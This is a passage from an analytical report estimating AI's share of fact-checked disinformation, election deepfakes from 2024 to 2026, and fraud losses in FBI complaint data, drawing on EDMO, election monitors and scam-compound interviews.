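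But in June the share rose to 15 percent, which EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) links to a fashion for AI videos of football fans in the stadiums, many of them sexualised. In July it reached 18 percent, according to EDMO figures reported in Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026). Fact-checkers published 253 articles on AI content that month, about as many as in December, when Sora was available. By July, the people making the fakes had found other generators that worked well enough.

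Two sporting events allow a rough comparison of AI's share of debunked content before and after Sora closed. In February, when the Winter Olympics took place and Sora was still available, the share was 17 percent. EDMO's *Disinformation uses the Olympics to spread anti-Ukrainian false news* (2026) includes fake images and videos of Ukrainian athletes among its examples. The World Cup began on 11 June, after the closure, and the share was slightly lower than February's in June, at 15 percent, and slightly higher in July, at 18 percent.

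The closure of Sora may have lowered the share temporarily, if its users needed a couple of months to move to other tools. AI made up 13 percent of the articles in April and May and 17 percent in June and July. If nothing else changed, the closure would account for that gap of about four points. But the share also fell by three points in February, while Sora was still running, and fell again in August, when EDMO's account mentions no such closure. Swings of this size are normal in the series.

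EDMO doesn't record which generator made each fake, so its numbers can't distinguish between the two explanations. They do show that by the summer Sora added little to the falsehoods that fact-checkers handled, because the next-best tool had largely replaced it. A safeguard that only one company applies, such as withdrawing an app or refusing certain prompts, would face the same problem wherever good substitutes exist. The tally doesn't measure whether the replacements were as realistic or fooled as many people.

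### Which false stories spread furthest

Each month, EDMO also lists the false stories that circulated most widely, based on the fact-checkers' reports, and maps the countries where they appeared. The list measures geographical spread rather than views, but it allows a second estimate of AI's importance.

Ten of these lists, for every month from October 2025 to June 2026 and for September, contain 42 stories. EDMO describes 8 of them (19 percent) as AI-generated. For another 7, it mentions AI alongside misleading or out-of-context material, as with the videos of Venezuelans celebrating the capture of President Nicolás Maduro in January. AI had some part in at least 15 of the 42 stories (36 percent), and probably in slightly more. December's list includes images of Muslims attacking Christmas markets without mentioning AI, but EDMO says elsewhere in the same brief that AI-generated content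 helped to spread that story.

AI appears more often among the stories that spread furthest than among fact-checks in general. The difference was greatest in October, when three out of four stories involved AI, compared with 12 percent of the articles. Part of the reason may be that pictures, such as those of a hurricane or of President Volodymyr Zelensky in platform shoes, need no translation. A "story" here is often a bundle of many posts, which is more likely than a single post to contain something made with AI, so the comparison with 16 percent exaggerates the difference.

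Even so, most of the stories that spread furthest were low-tech. In May, the four that spread furthest were a claim that the hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship was staged, exaggerated pictures of an anti-immigration march in London, a story that Donald Trump had bowed to Xi Jinping, and a claim that a drone that hit Romania was a Ukrainian false-flag operation. EDMO attributes none of them to AI.

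### Other counts, and how harmful the fakes are

The share depends heavily on the archive. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI in 94 of 379 fact-checked claims worldwide in May 2026, or 25 percent, compared with EDMO's 11 percent for the same month. ImageWhisperer uses Google's Gemini model to classify the claims, and its sample is unstable. The sample shrank by 56 percent from April to May, while EDMO's total shrank by 5 percent. ImageWhisperer also reported a 68 percent drop in AI claims, which implies that AI's share was about 34 percent in April. AI's share fell from April to May in both series, which makes the decline more credible than either estimate of the share.

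Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported in October 2026 that AI accounted for nearly a quarter of its checks, a large share for a technology that hardly featured in fact-checks a few years ago. EDMO's figure for September was 15 percent, but that is an average across 35 organisations, and one organisation's choices can differ a good deal from it. Full Fact also found in 2026 that the misleading use of genuine material, such as a real photograph with a false caption, is more common than fabrication.

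Full Fact found that 46 of the 112 AI items it studied had substantive potential for harm, and 66 had little or none. If those items are typical of its AI checks, about 10 percent of everything it checks is an AI fake that could do substantive harm. EDMO's October examples range from a video of a dog saving a child to a deepfake of the British fund manager Anthony Bolton in an investment scam, which could cost viewers their savings.

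Potential for harm is a judgement about what could happen if people believed an item and acted on it, so it doesn't establish that anyone was hurt. We also can't conclude from the 41 percent rate that AI fakes are less dangerous than other falsehoods. That comparison would require the same rating for the remaining three quarters of the checks, and many false captions and invented quotations are trivial too. The result does weaken the common inference that a rise in AI fakes means a proportionate rise in harm.

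All of these figures depend on which claims fact-checkers choose to check. They can't check everything, and they tend to pick claims that are spreading, that matter to their readers and that evidence can settle. A viral AI clip often meets all three conditions. Fact-checkers' archives leave out private messages, closed groups and most attempts at fraud, such as a lie told to one pensioner over the phone, because fact-checkers never see or hear them, whether or not the liar used AI. The 16 percent figure therefore applies only to public falsehoods that were visible enough for a journalist to notice.

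## What election monitoring found, from 2024 to 2026

Many people expected AI fakes to do the most damage in elections. Unlike most subjects in fact-checkers' archives, elections have published results in which researchers can look for an effect. But most monitors only counted fakes, so there is much better evidence on how often people used AI in campaigns than on what it changed. More than 1.6 billion people voted in over 70 elections in 2024. Just after the year ended, Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that experts thought AI-generated content had less impact than expected.

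### The 2024 counts

The News Literacy Project, a US education nonprofit, collected about 1,000 falsehoods about the 2024 US election and linked 6 percent of them to generative AI. Kapoor and Narayanan report in a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the project found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. If both figures describe the same collection, about 42 percent of the falsehoods were cheapfakes and roughly half involved neither cheapfakes nor AI. The gap was wider in some other countries. One Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheapfakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh cheapfakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

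In December 2024 Meta reported an even lower figure, with AI content about elections, politics and social topics making up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around that year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and the total it used included misinformation unrelated to the vote.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found 27 AI items that had gone viral, 16 about the British election and 11 about the French and European Parliament elections, according to *AI disinformation had no impact on 2024 European elections, report finds*, a news summary of the study. Most reinforced views that people already held. The institute didn't count viral falsehoods made without AI, so its total doesn't show what share of viral falsehoods were made with AI. The European Commission's *Report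 on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) found that the European vote ran smoothly overall and without major incidents, but that finding concerns the conduct of the election, not what influenced voters.

### How plausible the AI fakes looked

In *Visual Misinformation and Election Campaigns*, Anstead and Cammaerts (2025) of the London School of Economics collected material on the 2024 campaigns in Belgium, France, the United Kingdom and the United States from social media feeds instead of fact-checks. On each platform in each country, they set up one dummy account that followed prominent right-wing users and another that followed left-wing ones. For about six weeks around each vote, research assistants checked the feeds daily and saved any misleading picture or video, including real footage with a false label. The team coded the resulting 402 items by hand.

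AI had generated 49 percent of the items in the collection, far more than the News Literacy Project's 6 percent. One reason is that the collection contained only visual material. Another may be that an assistant scrolling through a feed notices an odd-looking AI image more easily than a real photograph from the wrong year, which looks normal.

The coders rated 25 percent of all the items credible. On average, the AI-generated items were less plausible than those that people had edited, dubbed or misattributed. The material was often not meant to convince anyone, and about 39 percent of it was satirical or humorous, including a deepfake of the British politician Nigel Farage playing the video game Minecraft.

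Anstead and Cammaerts describe the United States as an exception, where 69.1 percent of AI items were credible compared with 16.3 percent of the others. These two figures are almost certainly swapped. Their table puts AI at 60 percent of the American items and credible material at 37 percent. The figures as printed would make about 48 percent of all the items credible, while swapping them gives 37 percent. The American data therefore probably fit the general finding, and show it more strongly than the other countries' data do.

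The credibility ratings are the coders' opinions and don't measure whether users believed the items. The dummy accounts never liked or shared anything, so their feeds differed from those of real partisans, and the researchers don't treat the sample as representative. The material dates from 2024, and image and video generators have improved a great deal since then, so the gap in plausibility may have narrowed.

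### What 78 AI cases would have cost without AI

To study what AI had added to the 2024 elections, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 entries in the WIRED AI Elections Project, a list of known uses of AI to make political content that year. They first judged whether the maker of each piece of content had meant to deceive. They counted fake footage of a candidate saying something the candidate never said as deceptive, but not parodies, a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question, or a campaign's open use of AI to translate a speech.

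This left 39 deceptive cases and 39 others. The others included a Californian candidate with laryngitis who typed messages for a clone of his own voice to read to voters. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of these they apparently aimed to improve the material, not to mislead. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the remaining 35 tried to deceive people about politics.

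For each deceptive case, the two researchers estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. In one example, Donald Trump shared images during the campaign that suggested the singer Taylor Swift and crowds of her fans supported him. Somebody could have made similar images without AI by adding a slogan to an existing photograph of Swift, or by handing out free T-shirts at a rally and photographing the people who put them on. Two of the images were real photographs of a Trump supporter who liked Swift.

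The low cost of making fakes without AI doesn't prove that AI made no difference, because cutting the price from $300 to almost nothing could still bring in many more. The rest of their argument is therefore about demand. People look for information that fits their views and are less sceptical when they find it. Those who already agree with a false story don't need a realistic video to accept it, and people on the other side are very hard to convince, however good the video is. Additional fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same small group of partisans, who already see a lot of such material.

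Kapoor and Narayanan had argued earlier that influence campaigns are limited mainly by distribution, which AI doesn't make cheaper. They also list previous alarms, such as those over OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's openly released LLaMA in 2023, and report no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with either. They conclude that asking why people want falsehoods explains more than asking who can produce them. They add that the argument may apply best to close, polarised races in which the main parties can reach voters equally well.

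### Speed, volume, language and the sample

The dollar cost of a fake doesn't reflect how long it takes to make. A voice actor may charge little, but someone has to find and brief one, and the actor may refuse. In the last days of a campaign, either problem could keep the fake from appearing at all. But many cheapfakes are as fast to make as deepfakes. Cutting one word from a speech or putting a false caption on an old photograph takes minutes. AI's speed advantage matters mainly when the fake needs a particular person to say something new.

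Kapoor and Narayanan answer the objection that it also leaves out volume by arguing that more clips don't create more attention. That is plausible for a country where both sides already flood the internet, but less so where one side can pay for distribution, as in Hungary in 2026.

Language is a third difficulty, because a hired actor usually works in only one or two, while AI can translate and dub a clip into many. *Four General Elections, Four Information Battlegrounds* (Cesarini, 2026) follows a hoax about the private conduct of Péter Magyar, Hungary's new prime minister, that spread in 13 other languages within weeks of his taking office. But in the four elections it compares, the stories that crossed borders were about internationally known figures. Stories about a country's own institutions or legal disputes tended to stay in that country, although AI could have translated them just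 as easily. Foreign audiences' interest in the stories seems to have mattered more than how easily they could be translated.

The sample of 78 is small for a year in which more than a billion people voted. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the database may have many gaps, and compare it with a list by the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, which has 133 entries but starts in September 2023. The similar size is only partly reassuring, because both lists, like the incident databases, contain only fakes that somebody noticed and reported. Kapoor and Narayanan give only a few examples of how they judged intent, and no measure of how often independent coders would have agreed.

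They leave financial scams out of their conclusion. A more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing, and the harm falls on individual victims.

### Hungary, April 2026

Viktor Orbán's governing party, Fidesz, used AI more heavily in Hungary's parliamentary election than any party in the 2024 studies. Political Capital, a research institute in Budapest, followed the campaign. Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Synthetic Influence* that no other EU country had seen so many deepfakes from government actors. In one realistic 33-second video, a girl waits for her father to return from war, and enemy soldiers capture and execute him. The video had about 1.5 million plays on two Fidesz pages by 10 March. NEM, a pro-government campaign group, published a cartoon-style video that reached 28 million plays.

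Hungary has only 8.1 million registered voters, so these totals include a lot of repeat viewing. One NEM video, in which a Santa Claus from Magyar's party, Tisza, hands out harmful presents, had 17 million views. According to Meta's records, the paid adverts for it reached at least 1.9 million different users.

Much of the audience came from paid advertising. Meta had banned political adverts on Facebook, but often classified these adverts as political only after they had run for some time. Two pages of unknown origin, "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path", had few followers and ran 473 adverts between them, all aimed at a single constituency. Four of their videos had between 182,000 and 210,000 plays each, in a constituency with about 76,000 voters. AI made the videos cheap to produce, but they would have reached few people without the advertising, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about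 distribution.

Some of the material was not meant to look real. Viktor Orbán stated that AI had made a video in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, phones Magyar with instructions. Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's campaign chief, posted a fake video of Magyar making statements about pension cuts that had come from other people linked to Tisza. Magyar announced a criminal complaint.

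Most of this was simple AI use. The war video is harder to classify, because generators from two years earlier would have struggled with it. However, a governing party could have paid for a film crew, so even there AI may mainly have saved money and time. Cesarini also reports that a large part of the manipulation in Hungary consisted of cheapfakes, but that category is broader than this report's because it includes some real footage combined with synthetic images.

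In late March, Political Capital asked 1,000 adults by telephone whether AI videos had fooled them, which counts of videos can't show. About 73 percent said they had seen political videos they believed were made or altered with AI. Of these, 52 percent had at some point been unsure whether a video was real, and 37 percent had believed one and later learned that it was fake. If the 37 percent refers only to those who had seen such videos, about 27 percent of all respondents had been fooled at least once.

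The survey relies on people's own reports, and viewers who never discovered that a video was fake couldn't report it. Among Tisza's supporters, 88 percent said they had seen AI videos, compared with 53 percent of Fidesz's, even though Fidesz and its allies published most of them. Fidesz's supporters may have been less likely to identify the videos as AI. The survey is still good evidence that AI videos deceived a substantial number of voters, but it had no question about whether anyone changed their vote.

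Fidesz lost, and Krekó, Demény and colleagues, in *Hungary's 2026 Election*, judge the AI campaign only partially successful. They offer several explanations: nine in ten Hungarians considered such videos unacceptable in politics, Magyar was a trusted challenger who could contest the government's claims and who talked about healthcare and corruption, and independent media had built a large audience. These are plausible, but one election can't show which factor mattered or whether Fidesz would have done even worse without the videos.

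### Other elections in 2025 and 2026

The Hungarian pattern was not typical. In Bulgaria, which also voted in the second quarter of 2026, AI played only a minor direct role, according to Cesarini. The main feature was coordinated posting, with nearly 49,000 messages across 42 linked Telegram channels. In Cyprus, investigators found selective editing, real footage placed in a misleading order and some synthetic audio. Fact-checkers traced the supposed evidence for one set of corruption and abuse allegations to a German quiz site, a television documentary and machine-translated text. Malta had large amounts of mass-produced AI content, mostly intended to ridicule politicians.

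Fact-checkers who covered the Philippine midterm elections of May 2025 also found that cheapfakes were more common than deepfakes. In the Dutch election that October, there was fairly little AI content, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times the engagement of standard political content, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). That figure applies to the most successful posts, not the average one, and engagement includes angry or mocking comments.

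False allegations of electoral fraud were the largest reported theme of disinformation in Spain's general election of 29 November 2026. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) cites the fact-checking alliance Comprobado, which found that a quarter of the falsehoods it debunked alleged fraud, such as rigged counts or manipulated voter lists. People have made such allegations in many earlier elections, and they don't need images to make them. AI videos and fake opinion polls also targeted candidates on all sides.

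### The US midterms of November 2026

By early October 2026, Ridout and Franz (2026) had tracked $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political adverts in the United States. After the vote, Deck (2026) reported that campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the midterms. That was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle, which implies only about $60,000 in 2024. The $187 million is still less than 2 percent of the estimated total of more than $10 billion for all campaign advertising.

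Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. An undisclosed video is not necessarily deceptive, since it may be an obvious cartoon. But Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, examined a conservative nonprofit's AI adverts that misrepresented the positions of Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Attack adverts misrepresented candidates long before AI, using actors' voices and unflattering photographs.

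The election result is a crude test of the AI adverts' effect, because groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind 90 percent of them. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that the party suffered heavy losses and that Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won. The adverts were therefore not enough to win the election, but they may still have had an effect, since voters may have turned against the Republicans for other reasons and the adverts may have limited the losses. Estimating their effect would require comparing similar voters who did and didn't see them. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

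NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tracked false claims about the midterms whether or not they involved AI. By 19 October it had found 382 appearances of 27 claims on 12 platforms, and 55 percent of the appearances were on X, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). A week later the total was 432 appearances of 32 claims. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes that NewsGuard doesn't state that AI generated every claim, so the tracker can't be used to calculate the share that involved AI. It also doesn't measure how many people saw each appearance.

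The falsehoods were predictable. Brouard and Harper (2026) noted in *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* that election misinformation often follows the same pattern every cycle. This fits a demand-based explanation, in which the audience's suspicions stay much the same while the tools change.

### Whether the AI share rose

None of these monitors repeated a 2024 count in 2026 with the same method, so the change in AI's share of election falsehoods can't be calculated. Indirect evidence suggests that it rose. Spending on AI adverts in the United States went from almost nothing to $187 million, a governing party in Europe built much of its campaign on AI videos, and AI's share of the articles in EDMO's monthly series grew in late 2025. The rise was uneven, though, as Bulgaria and Cyprus show.

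Changes in platform moderation complicate any comparison with 2024. Democracy Reporting International, which monitored six national elections in the EU between 2023 and 2025, observed that major platforms cut back their efforts against inauthentic content and spam after Trump's re-election. Weaker moderation could have increased the number of AI fakes and cheapfakes in circulation, even if people made no more of them.

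### Whether any fake changed a vote

An effect seems most plausible in Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023. Two days before the vote, during a legal moratorium on campaigning, a fake audio recording spread on Facebook and TikTok. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Demény and colleagues note that polls in the final week had put Robert Fico's party, Smer, 0.5 to 1.5 points ahead, and that it won by 4.9 points. They treat the wider gap as a visible effect of the recording.

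The polls can't support that conclusion. When two parties each have about 20 percent in a poll of 1,000 people, the margin of error on the lead between them is about four points. The final lead was 3.4 to 4.4 points larger than the polls had suggested, so sampling error could explain most or all of the difference, even without counting voters who decided late for other reasons. Smer was also ahead in both polls before the recording appeared. The recording may have moved some votes, but nobody has shown how many.

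None of the other monitors measured an effect on votes either. This is weak evidence that the fakes were harmless, because counting them can't detect such an effect. Ordinary polls would miss a half-point shift, which could still decide a close race. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes AI's effectiveness in elections as an open question, even after researchers met to discuss it days before the midterms.

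### Harm that vote totals miss

In October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake video appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Connolly won with 63 percent of first-preference votes. Demény and colleagues report that her support fell from 44 to 40 percent around the time of the video, but they cite a different news article for each figure, and the article for the lower one is headlined "Connolly extends commanding lead over Humphreys in final presidential election poll". The drop may therefore reflect a difference between polls rather than a reaction to the video.

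The video still caused considerable confusion among Connolly's supporters. A fake withdrawal can do harm without changing anyone's opinion of the candidate, by persuading supporters that voting is pointless. AI may also add more than usual here, because a video of the candidate announcing the withdrawal is more likely than a forged press release to convince supporters. Because those supporters don't want to believe the claim, Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about demand applies less well here.

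Fakes also make people doubt real footage, as with the genuine videos of Netanyahu. Kapoor and Narayanan call this the "liar's dividend", because it lets politicians dismiss embarrassing recordings as AI-generated, but their review doesn't cover it. The closest measure of this doubt is the 52 percent of Hungarian viewers who had been unsure about a video, although the survey didn't ask whether they had rejected a genuine one. Chatbots are little help in spotting fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of those tested by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, couldn't identify AI-generated media.

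Some of the harm falls on the people in the fakes. The significant AI case that Cesarini found in Bulgaria was a smear campaign against a woman journalist. She was not a candidate, so the harm to her could not show up in any party's vote. In Hungary, a NEM video of Magyar in a straitjacket, muttering in a psychiatric isolation room, had 7.4 million views. Few viewers can have taken it for real footage, but it was still degrading. Similarly, Anstead and Cammaerts argue that racist and strongman images like those in their collection help radical activists find one another and strengthen false narratives, even when nobody mistakes them for photographs.

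## How much reported fraud involves AI

Kapoor and Narayanan excluded financial scams from their conclusion about election deepfakes, but scams make up most of the malicious use in incident databases. Fraud is easier to measure than political deception in one respect, because victims can report how much money they lost. Police forces collect these reports whether or not AI was involved, so researchers can use them to estimate AI's share of both cases and losses.

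The largest set of figures comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) takes complaints from the public about online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* counts 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. IC3 labelled 22,364 of these complaints (2.2 percent) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3 percent of the total). The report is the first to count AI-related complaints, so IC3's figures can't show whether AI's share is rising.

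### Shares by type of fraud

Investment fraud, in which victims put money into fake or misrepresented investments, accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71 percent. It is also the largest source of losses overall, at $8.65 billion. The table shows AI's share for some of the main crime types, calculated from the FBI's counts.

| Crime type | AI share of complaints | AI share of losses | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
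|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 6.0% | 7.3% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 0.5% | 1.0% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Tech and customer support | 1.2% | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Confidence and romance | 2.7% | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 0.8% | 0.9% | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Employment | 2.8% | 3.5% | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 0.4% | 4.8% | $12,800 | $1,100 |
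| Ransomware | 0.4% | 0% | $0 | $9,000 |
| All complaints | 2.2% | 4.3% | $39,900 | $20,700 |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier and direct a company to wire money to the wrong account. Only 135 of 24,768 complaints about this fraud have the AI label, although voice clones and fluent AI-written emails seem well suited to it. The press mentions voice cloning most often in connection with fake emergency calls from relatives. The FBI puts losses to these "distress" scams at just over $5 million, about 0.6 percent of all AI-related losses.

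The zero for ransomware means only that none of the 16 victims who mentioned AI reported a loss. The FBI warns that its total for ransomware losses is artificially low, because some companies report no amount and the total usually leaves out lost business and repairs. A company whose files have been locked also has little way of knowing whether the attackers used a language model to write the ransomware.

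### Why the average loss is higher with AI

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the type of fraud, so it does not show that AI lets criminals take nearly twice as much from each victim. Investment fraud has a high average loss with or without AI, and among complaints that have a crime type, it makes up 32 percent of the AI-related ones but only about 10 percent overall.

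If every AI-related complaint had involved the average loss for its crime type, losses would have totaled about $667 million. Actual losses were $799 million, 20 percent higher. Among all complaints with a crime type, the AI-related ones had an average loss 124 percent higher than the rest, so the mix of crime types accounts for most of the gap.

The remaining 20 percent may not be due to AI either. Someone who lost their savings has more reason to find out how the fraud worked, and to mention AI when reporting it, than someone who lost $200. The pattern also varies by crime type, with AI-related losses lower than average in romance fraud and tech support fraud. The average phishing loss is more than eleven times higher with AI, but that figure is based on 803 complaints, and a few large losses could produce it. Age doesn't explain the difference, since complainants over 60 lost 39 percent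 of the AI-related money and 37 percent of all the money.

### Complaints without a crime type

The rows of the FBI's AI table don't add up to its totals. They contain 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints and about $95 million with no crime type. The main table has a similar gap, with 768,452 complaints in its rows out of just over a million. The report doesn't explain either gap.

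An FBI table for complainants over 60, whose totals match those for Alabama, has an extra row called "No Lead Value". The complaints add up exactly when that row is included. The row probably holds complaints with no assigned crime type, and leaving it out of the national tables would explain the missing complaints. It wouldn't explain the missing money, because the row lists zero losses. The idea that these complaints have no crime type also fits badly with the FBI's statement that the AI label is available only after someone has selected a crime type.

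The gap has little effect on the main result. If the missing $95 million all belonged to investment fraud, AI's share of investment losses would rise from 7.3 percent to about 8 percent. But the shares of complaints by type are less certain, because 40 percent of AI-related complaints are missing from the rows.

### How a complaint gets the AI label

Each complaint has one crime type and may also have descriptors, which the FBI uses to track the criminals' medium or tool. "AI Related" is a descriptor, like "Cryptocurrency". By the FBI's definition, it applies when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the crime type and an adjusted loss.

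The label therefore means that the complaint mentioned AI, not that an investigator found a video or recording to be synthetic. It also doesn't identify the tool the criminals used, so the figures don't distinguish simple AI use from misuse that depends on frontier AI. Because the label relies on what victims write, it can miss fraud that involved AI and include fraud that didn't.

Victims may not notice that a scammer used AI. They can't tell whether a language model polished two months of messages from a supposed investor or a well-written email from a supposed supplier. The FBI argues that total investment losses of more than $8 billion show that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but the total would be just as large if most of the scammers had used no AI. The FBI may still be right, but showing that would take evidence from the scammers or their messages.

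The opposite error occurs when AI was only part of the sales pitch. Many fraudulent schemes promise profits from automated AI trading, so victims will mention AI when describing them even if the scammers used none. The two kinds of case can be hard to separate. Victims of the Quantum AI scheme in the AI Incident Database would mention AI just by naming it, but some of its adverts also used deepfakes of businessmen and politicians. Other complaints may involve AI without any deception. In the copyright and counterfeiting category, 63 AI-related complaints account for 38 percent of all losses, and a complaint that an AI company copied someone's work would fit the definition.

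SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The true figure could be lower, because some of the labelled losses may not involve criminals using AI, but the possible undercount is much larger. If none of the labelled investment losses involved AI, the AI share of all losses would fall from 4.3 percent to 1.3 percent. The unlabelled losses are $20 billion, so even a modest rate of unnoticed AI use among them would raise the share by much more than those 3 points.

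### How much unnoticed AI it would take to reach half

For AI to be involved in most of the $20.877 billion in reported losses, AI-related losses would have to exceed $10.44 billion, about 11.7 times the reported $893 million. That would mean victims mentioned AI in cases accounting for only about one dollar in twelve lost to AI-assisted fraud. For investment fraud alone, AI-related losses would have to exceed $4.32 billion, about 6.8 times the reported $632 million.

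If every investment scam had used AI, and other types of fraud had used it only as much as reported, AI would have been involved in 43 percent of all losses. Reaching half would take another $1.5 billion in AI-related losses from crimes such as business email compromise and tech support fraud.

### What scammers report using

The best evidence on unnoticed AI use comes from people who have worked in scam compounds, guarded sites in Southeast Asia where criminal groups force trafficked people to defraud strangers online. According to the FBI, such groups are behind most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Most were low-level workers, and 30 were more senior, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

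These scams have three stages. Workers first send large numbers of messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. They then spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance with those who remain. When the victim trusts them, they pass the conversation to a senior operator, who gets the victim to invest through a fake trading platform. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on the first two stages, where the work is mostly scripted text.

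From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in this period reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to make drafts sound more fluent or upper-class, translate messages into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and write replies based on the victim's earlier messages. Thirty mentioned using VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach the service. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Short video calls with a swapped face were also routine, and were meant to convince victims that the attractive person in the profile was real.

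No interviewee reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Fewer than 35 percent described groups testing tools that let one worker hold several conversations at once. The main obstacle was cost, since insiders considered trafficked labour cheaper than access to a model. That may change as models become cheaper. Gressel and colleagues expect full automation eventually, though they think senior staff will keep handling the final stage, where a mistake can waste weeks of work.

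The researchers found their 34 interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and a sample that small can't represent an industry with more than 500 suspected sites. But the accounts are strikingly similar, and the interviewees had less reason than a security company to exaggerate the role of AI.

Most of the AI use described is simple, although the tool was a frontier product. Translation software and older language models could also have turned a worker's draft into decent Spanish. The scams worked before ChatGPT, when workers copied replies from a script.

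Gressel and colleagues also tested whether automation would make the scams more effective. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human, but one was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers agreed when the AI asked, and four agreed when the human did. The human partners had only six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps, so the experiment doesn't show that AI would outperform an experienced scammer. It does suggest that models that were no longer the newest by 2026 can do much of a scammer's work.

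### AI-written email

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda measured AI use in unsolicited and malicious emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can know for certain whether a person or an AI wrote an email, so the researchers assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025). If a detector flagged any of these as AI-written, it had probably made a mistake, and they could use such mistakes to calibrate it.

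A study of Barracuda's data estimated that by April 2025 AI had written at least 51 percent of spam but only about 14 percent of business email compromise messages. The lower figure makes sense because a short note asking a colleague to pay an invoice needs little writing. Barracuda sells protection against such emails and has an interest in the result, but the study's calibration makes it far more credible than most industry estimates. The sample includes only emails that Barracuda's systems caught, and those they missed may differ.

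The FBI's figures for the same crime are far below the 14 percent, with AI accounting for 0.5 percent of complaints and 1.0 percent of losses. If 14 percent of the losses had involved AI-written emails, they would have come to about $427 million, 14 times the reported $30 million. The comparison is rough because the emails in the sample were attempts, while the FBI's losses come from attempts that succeeded. It is still the clearest sign that the FBI's label misses most AI use in at least one type of fraud.

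The 14-fold multiplier can't apply to every type of fraud, because 14 times the AI-related investment losses would exceed total investment losses. It also doesn't show that AI caused the additional losses. According to Columbia Engineering, the attackers mainly used AI to fix typing and grammar mistakes and didn't change their strategies.

### Whether half is plausible

If any use of AI counts, including translation, AI was plausibly involved in more than half of investment fraud losses in 2025. Cryptocurrency schemes accounted for 84 percent of those losses, so the total would exceed half if scammers used AI in 60 percent of cryptocurrency losses and nowhere else. The compound interviews suggest that the rate of AI use in cryptocurrency schemes was higher than 60 percent.

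AI is less likely to have been involved in half of all losses. Even if it was involved in every cryptocurrency investment scam, it would also have to be involved in nearly a quarter of all other losses to reach that share. The 14 percent for business email compromise is lower, though it was rising in 2025. A share of around 40 percent seems more likely than one well above half, but either would come mostly from scams in which workers in compounds use ChatGPT to write messages.

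AI is unlikely to be involved in half of fraud cases if we count only those where the victim saw or heard a fake, such as a cloned voice or a celebrity deepfake. Victims are more likely to notice this kind of AI or learn about it later. But face-swapped calls were routine in the compounds, and some victims may never have suspected them, so the true share could be several times higher than the reported one.

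None of these shares measures how much AI added to fraud. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, and then to $20.9 billion in 2025. They grew about 57 percent a year in the first period and 27 percent a year in the second, although the annual increase in dollars was slightly larger in the second. Many other things also changed, including the price of cryptocurrency and people's willingness to report. The figures contain no obvious jump that could be attributed to AI, but they don't rule out an effect.

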